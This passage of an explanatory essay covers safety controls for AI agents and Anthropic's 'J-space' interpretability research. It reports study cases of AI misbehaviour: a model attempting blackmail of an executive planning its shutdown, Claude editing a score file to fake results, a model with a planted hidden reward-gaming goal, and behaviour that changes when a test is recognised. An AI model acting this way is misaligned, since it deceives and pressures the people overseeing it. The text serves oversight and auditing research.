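Even that guarantee depends on the state $x$ being correct. An out-of-date backup log would mislead a BDI agent too, but a language model creates a new problem if it writes part of the state. Suppose the log is an untidy text file and a model call converts it into records. The proof then shows only that each deletion follows a record written by a model. If possible, ordinary code should fill in every field that the governor tests.

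The governor cannot check some conditions itself. If the rule is to delete only files from finished projects, a model or a person has to judge whether a project has finished. The governor can require this judgement before a deletion, but it cannot check whether the judgement is correct. It can still limit the damage from a mistake, for instance by moving files to a folder that keeps them for a month.

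The governor also has to cover every action that can destroy a file. A "move" command may overwrite a file with the same name, and a rule about deletions would not prevent that. The code above avoids this by refusing every command it doesn't list.

Dignum and Dignum give a good reason for making refusal the default. If an agent stops, the user can fix the problem at once, but if it does the wrong thing, other agents may act on the result before anyone notices, and somebody then has to work out what to undo. In one of their examples, an agent can't get an appointment with the right person, so it books one with somebody else who is free. They suggest starting with a traditional agent, using a language model only for particular parts, and having the agent check that each result is as expected.

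Fan and Lan observe that current systems often leave the governor implicit in application code or delegate its decisions to another model call. If the governor $G$ is a model call, the proof no longer works, because nobody can predict how that model will handle every proposal. A second model may catch many mistakes, but it adds only another soft prohibition.

### Rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what has happened before. For example, the team may want the agent to notify a file's owner before deleting it. In temporal logic, which describes how events follow each other, the rule is

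$$\neg\,\text{delete}(f)\ \ \mathcal{W}\ \ \text{notified}(f)$$

The symbol $\mathcal{W}$ means that the left side has to stay true until the right side becomes true, if it ever does.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses rules of this type to monitor agents as they run. The monitor tracks what each rule still requires. The deletion rule, for example, requires nothing more once the agent has notified the owner. When the monitor predicts a violation, it intervenes. One version adds the remaining requirement to the prompt in plain English, with an instruction to double-check.

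The agents in these experiments received their rules at every step and still broke some of them. Monitoring consistently reduced violations in three test environments without significantly hurting task performance. A reminder in the prompt leaves the final choice to the model, so it cannot guarantee compliance. But a governor could use the same formula to block the deletion.

It's better to evaluate these formulas with code than with a language model. Smaller models made more errors even on simple formulas, and the most capable ones did worse on complex formulas than on simple ones. Someone also has to define what counts as "notified". If an email to an old address counts, the agent can satisfy the formula without the owner finding out.

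### Instructions and data

Governors and monitors limit what happens to a proposal. A designer can also limit which text is able to influence it. BDI programs do this by storing beliefs and goals separately. In the language that Dennis and colleagues use, `+b` adds a belief and `+!g` adds a goal. One of their robots receives messages about people trapped under rubble. Each message becomes a belief, and the robot sets out to free the person only because its program contains this line (slightly simplified):

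```
+human(X,Y)  →  +!free(human)
```

An engineer can read the lines of this form to find out which messages can change the robot's goals. If a disk agent built this way opened a file containing the sentence "the drafts folder can go", it would at most come to believe that the file contains this sentence. It would adopt the goal of deleting the folder only if a programmer had written a rule for such cases.

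A context window has no boundary between instructions and data, because both enter the model as one sequence. Scaffolds usually label where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. The model tends to weight text according to these labels, but it is not guaranteed to.

In Lee and colleagues' results, models were far more likely to follow a rule from the user than the same rule in a document. This may be a drawback, because organisations keep many of their rules in documents. Treating all documents strictly as data could make it worse. A more useful scaffold would let documents restrict what the agent may do but not give it new goals or permissions. The agent might then sometimes stop because of an outdated restriction, but a person could correct that more easily than a wrong deletion.

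A scaffold can recover part of the BDI boundary by using two model calls. The first writes the plan from the user's request, without access to the files. The second reads the files but can return only values for fixed fields, such as a date or a disk name, and code inserts those values into the plan. A misleading file can then cause a wrong value, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

This makes the agent less flexible. If a note in the finance folder says the backups have moved, the second call can't report it unless the designer has provided a field for that kind of information.

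### Safety proposals based on separate parts

Some alignment writers have suggested building much more powerful AI systems out of separate, limited parts. Wong collected several of these proposals in 2023. They share the idea that intelligent behaviour should come from components that are not themselves agents and that communicate in ways people can read.

Eric Drexler's open agency model separates setting goals, generating plans, evaluating them, carrying them out and evaluating the results, and different people or AI systems can handle each step. To free up space on the shared disk, several models might suggest plans, others might point out what each plan would destroy, and a person would choose. This resembles Fan and Lan's scheme, except that people and models do much of the governor's work, so the result depends on their judgement.

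David Dalrymple's more ambitious version would test plans in a detailed simulation of the world. It would cover the effects of an action, which Dennis and colleagues leave out, as well as the agent's beliefs about them. However, any guarantee would depend on the simulation being right about everything that matters. For example, a simulation of the disk might leave out the colleague who needs a file next month.

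The AI company Conjecture announced a related approach called cognitive emulation but published few details at first. It aimed to build highly capable systems from many models working together, each with roughly human abilities, instead of one superintelligent model. Wong planned an open agency that used only existing technology and a simpler model of the world.

Wong describes such architectures as "essentially fully interpretable and corrigible by design". This claim is too strong if the parts are language models, because the models may write unfaithful plans and share the same errors.

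In 2023 these proposals were mostly designs, and Wong reports no tests of them. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Drexler and Dalrymple had worked, closed in 2024. Dalrymple continued to develop the idea in Safeguarded AI, a publicly funded British research programme. Ordinary agent software now has some of the parts these proposals need. According to Fan and Lan, toolkits such as the OpenAI Agents SDK let developers add approvals and guardrails and interrupt a run. But developers have moved away from giving each model a short, narrow job, and now often let one model work in a loop for hours.

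How much capability an agent loses depends on the guarantee. Monitoring the order of events reduced capability only slightly in the experiments above. A governor reduces it more when its records are incomplete. For example, if 60 of 1,000 old files have no clear backup record and a person needs a minute to check each one, the backup rule adds an hour of work. Most teams would accept that to avoid losing their only copy of a file.

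A governor is much harder to write for an agent that negotiates contracts. The team can cap the price and require a person's signature, but "don't agree to anything we would regret" has no equivalent in code. To enforce that rule, the governor would have to either refuse most offers, which would leave the agent of little use, or rely on the model's description of them, which would make the rule a soft prohibition again.

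## What happens when the model absorbs the architecture?

A governor can check only what the model proposes, and more of the work behind a proposal now happens inside the model. In 2023, an agent that made a plan, criticised it and tried again usually did so because the scaffold called the model separately for each step. Developers have since trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce any text that tends to lead to a correct result, including plans, checks and abandoned attempts. After enough of this training, the model plans, checks and backtracks within one call.

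In the self-critique that Sumers and colleagues describe, the scaffold made separate calls for the answer, the criticism and the second answer. A reasoning model can write all three in one call, and nothing outside the model ensures that it includes the criticism. Much of what Newell called the control structure is therefore in the weights, and nobody wrote it explicitly. When the agent that tidies a shared disk had a separate Critic, an engineer could check the log to see whether the Critic had run. A reasoning model makes no separate Critic call, so the engineer has to find another way to tell whether the model checked anything before proposing to delete the budget spreadsheet.

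### What a scaffold still adds

A few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 kept the model the same and changed what surrounded it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, memory tools alone raised Qwen3-4B's average score by less than 2 percentage points, while training the model to use them added almost 9 more, so most of the gain came from the weights. Telling Mehta and Datta's ReAct agent to commit to a strategy didn't improve its accuracy. But Yuan and colleagues' elaborate system for writing Soar rules raised Qwen-Max's success rate by 25 points over a prompt with one example.

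The difference is probably that Soar ran each set of rules and returned a record of what happened. A prompt that only asks the model to think again adds no information. All three comparisons used models well behind the strongest of 2026. Those stronger models probably need such prompts even less.

The scaffold keeps other jobs however good the model becomes. It has to store what the disk agent must remember next week, run the agent's commands and enforce permissions such as the daily limit on deletions.

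### The Jacobian lens

If the planning and checking happen inside the model, an engineer needs a way to find them there, because written reasoning covers only part of them and may not be faithful. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the unwritten part, mostly in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They aimed to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to say them.

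A language model processes text as tokens and has a long vector of numbers at each one. The vector passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what comes next. Researchers can also apply $W_U$ to a vector from an earlier layer, but the result is often nonsense because earlier layers use different coordinates.

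The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to this vector would alter the final vector at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged the results over token positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

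The matrix $J_\ell$ then takes the place of all the remaining layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The averaging matters because a vector might make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text.

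For example, the researchers gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

The lens has one direction $v_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough directions could reproduce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. What they call the J-space consists of all vectors of the form

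$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The nearest vector of this form is the J-space component of the model's actual vector. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activity, and it has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

### Five properties of a workspace

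A list of plausible words could be a by-product of processing elsewhere. To test this, the researchers swapped words inside the model. They measured how much of a vector lay along each of two words' directions, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. With this and other methods, they looked for five properties that global workspace theory associates with information people can consciously access.

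One is that the model can report the content. When they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high on the lens just before the answer. After they swapped it for "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They also split a fuller representation of each concept into its J-space component, which made up about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

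The model can also control the content to some extent. When Claude was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither word was in the sentence. Telling the model to ignore a concept worked less well, since the concept still appeared more often than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

The spider example tests whether the model reasons with the content. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model apparently uses "spider" before it computes "8". This is evidence against the idea that the direction for "spider" simply includes a bit of "8".

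Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many operations can use the same content by swapping "France" for "China" in several prompts. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across all categories, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Facts about countries changed in 42 of 48 trials, but relations between numbers never changed, perhaps because the lens directions for small numbers don't match the ones the model calculates with.

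Longer arithmetic worked better. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is $63 + 7$. The same inserted number led to different answers, so the later layers must calculate with it and not just pass it on. This resembles the recombination that He and Wu test for, although the model has no separate modules that exchange messages.

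The last property is selectivity, which means that routine processing doesn't depend on the workspace. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model evidently uses the same fact in two ways, only one of which depends on the J-space.

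### What the model loses without it

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Results on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed.

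Claude hardly needed its J-space for multiple-choice exams, which can be demanding for people. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore oversimplifies when it describes Claude without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest defining "automatic" tasks as those that don't depend on it, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

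Without its J-space, the model solved mathematical word problems much better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written text can hold the intermediate results instead. A reasoning model thus has something like two working memories, one in the context window and one in its internal vectors, and people can read only the first without special tools. The disk agent could keep a short chain of reasoning about a file entirely in its internal vectors.

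### Looking for hidden assessments

The lens might therefore help auditors find assessments that a model doesn't write down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

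The researchers then suppressed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words. Claude now mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, although in most runs it still refused for ethical reasons. The experiment compared only runs with and without this suppression, so some other disturbance of the model might also have led to a few attempts.

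In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. The word closely matches what the model was doing, but a person could also have caught the cheating by reading the commands.

Models with planted goals provide a better test because their output can look normal. One such model tried to score well with the reward models used in training, which it believed had certain biases, and hid this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on the lens at the start of its answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. Applying $W_U$ directly, without the Jacobian correction, revealed neither word.

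Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor, which assessed 18 claims about what Claude had been thinking in six transcripts. In four transcripts, it did about as well as an auditor with natural-language autoencoders, a more resource-intensive tool that describes internal states in sentences. It did much worse in the other two. In one, Claude had answered an English message in Russian, and the lens showed no early sign that Claude took the user to be Russian. But the correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoders, so the comparison favours them.

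### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with concepts that it could put into words, changing what it would say if asked might also change how it reasons when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to train Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They ran the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each run at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
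3. They showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied them to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection, without training it on any of its actions in the task.

The researchers call this counterfactual reflection training because the later tests never ask for a reflection. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Another used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model graded the answers from 0, for openly admitting or refusing the deception, to 1, for actively promoting it. The researchers also suppressed the lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", which had become more prominent after training.

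| Average score (lower is better) | Original model | After training | Original, words suppressed | After training, words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role-play | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Both improvements are large. In the bug test, suppressing these words removed almost the whole difference between the two models, which is good evidence that the training worked through the J-space. The role-play result is weaker evidence, because suppression also made the original model worse and shrank the difference between the models only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the role-play improvement must therefore have come from something else.

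The training also makes the lens a little harder to interpret. If developers teach a model to have words like "honest" in its J-space, an auditor can no longer take those words as independent evidence of honesty and still has to test the model's behaviour separately.

### The limits of the lens

The lens can show only concepts that can be written as a single token. In the email test, blackmail appeared as "black", which an auditor might not recognise. The researchers tried two extensions for longer words and phrases, but one needs a vocabulary chosen in advance and the other needs two more trained models. Some of the lens's lists make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know why.

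Even a sensible list of words doesn't show how the words are related. Suppose the lens shows "backup", "old" and "missing" when the disk agent proposes a deletion. The model may have concluded that the backup is missing, or that an old file is missing from the backup, or only that it should check.

The comparison with the brain has limits too. Global workspace theory relies on separate specialised processes, but Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate input processors in Claude. In the brain, signals travel back and forth in loops, whereas the broadcast they describe happens in one forward pass, a single trip through the layers. However, they found that later layers amplify the lens directions up to ten times as strongly as random ones, and that a small group of components carries this content from token to token. Disabling these components reduced the rate at which Claude reported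 an inserted concept from 54% to 9%.

### Commentary and replication

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that most neuroscientists use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a testable, mechanistic version of their theory. They are also struck that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. They think a conscious machine needs self-monitoring and global availability, which is the ability to use a piece of information flexibly for many purposes. In their view, the J-space clearly provides global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring.

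Their main doubt concerned ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change in brain activity when a person becomes aware of something. In response to such questions, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a mixture of two countries in place of a country's name,

$$(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors for the two names at the model's input. In early layers, the model's internal vector changed gradually with $\alpha$. From about 38% of the way through, it was nearly always close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of ignition but still want to know whether the J-space has limits like those of human attention.

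When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Its capacity at first looked much larger than a person's three or four items because about 25 lens directions are active at once, but many of these are variations on one idea.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one that Anthropic ran, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and Claude had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Suppressing "France" in the earlier part of the workspace made Claude name France about five times as often. The model apparently needs the concept there to avoid saying it. Similarly, a prompt module may need to represent a secret to avoid mentioning it.

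The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. When Claude was told not to think about something but did anyway, the lens often showed "damn" or words for failure. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to error detection in people, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

Both commentators list large differences between Claude and people, including Claude's lack of a body and of lasting memories of past conversations. They still expect the question of subjective experience to dissolve once researchers understand how conscious information is processed. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

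Anthropic published this commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Butlin and colleagues, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, question what "broadcast" means in a system without separate modules. Words in the J-space can influence many computations without coordinating them as a workspace should. They think the results make consciousness in language models modestly more likely, but they remain highly uncertain.

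Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and considers the J-space a useful approximation of it. Nanda seems less concerned with whether it counts as a global workspace.

The replication is also consistent with a simpler explanation in some cases. To answer "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine general associations with France with the request for a capital, without identifying "France" as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well, as they did on some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation.

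*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, tried the lens on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. With a version of the spider prompt, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, earlier than it was without the Jacobian correction. This result comes from one prompt, and the article did not test whether changing the word changed Gemma's answer.

### Overseeing a part that nobody designed

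An engineer who reads ACT-R's buffers knows every fact that can affect the next step. An engineer who reads the J-space can miss some, because a fact can shape Claude's output without going through it, as the Spanish passage shows. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. If the lens shows "fake" while the disk agent reports on its work, the team has a reason to look more closely, but they learn much less if it shows nothing suspicious.

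The J-space also depends partly on the lens used to find it. The researchers think the lens captures the model's real workspace only approximately, and that other tools may find directions closer to it. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce false positives, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses for auditors to test. Each new model would need its own lens, and a team could use it only with access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial providers seldom give.

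The old architectures are still useful because they suggest what to look for. Some of their concepts already have partial support.

| Old concept | Hypothesis about a language model | Evidence from the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A few representations hold intermediate results for later steps | 21, 42 and 49 appear in order; removing the J-space ruins two-step reasoning |
| Chunking | Practised tasks run without the workspace | Claude continues a Spanish passage after the swap, but nobody tracked a task as practice moved it out |
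| Intention | A plan restricts earlier choices | Claude plans a rhyme, and swapping "fight" for "light" changes the word before it from "coming" to "morning" |
| Impasse | The model registers a conflict before it acts | "BUT" appears when researchers make Claude choose an option it dislikes |

ACT-R's time-based decay is a less promising hypothesis. A language model can retrieve its internal vectors from any earlier point in the context. When Claude read a list of animals, animal words stayed in the J-space until the list changed to colours, then disappeared within a few words. Interference from a new topic explains this better than the passing of time.

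The last row of the table is probably the most important for control. In Soar, an impasse stops the choice and opens a substate to resolve it. When Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose the option Claude disliked, "BUT" appeared on the lens, a sign of conflict, yet Claude still argued for that option in 88% of cases. A scaffold could add a similar stop by pausing the disk agent whenever such a signal was strong. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, and the team would first have to count how many harmless deletions the pauses interrupted.
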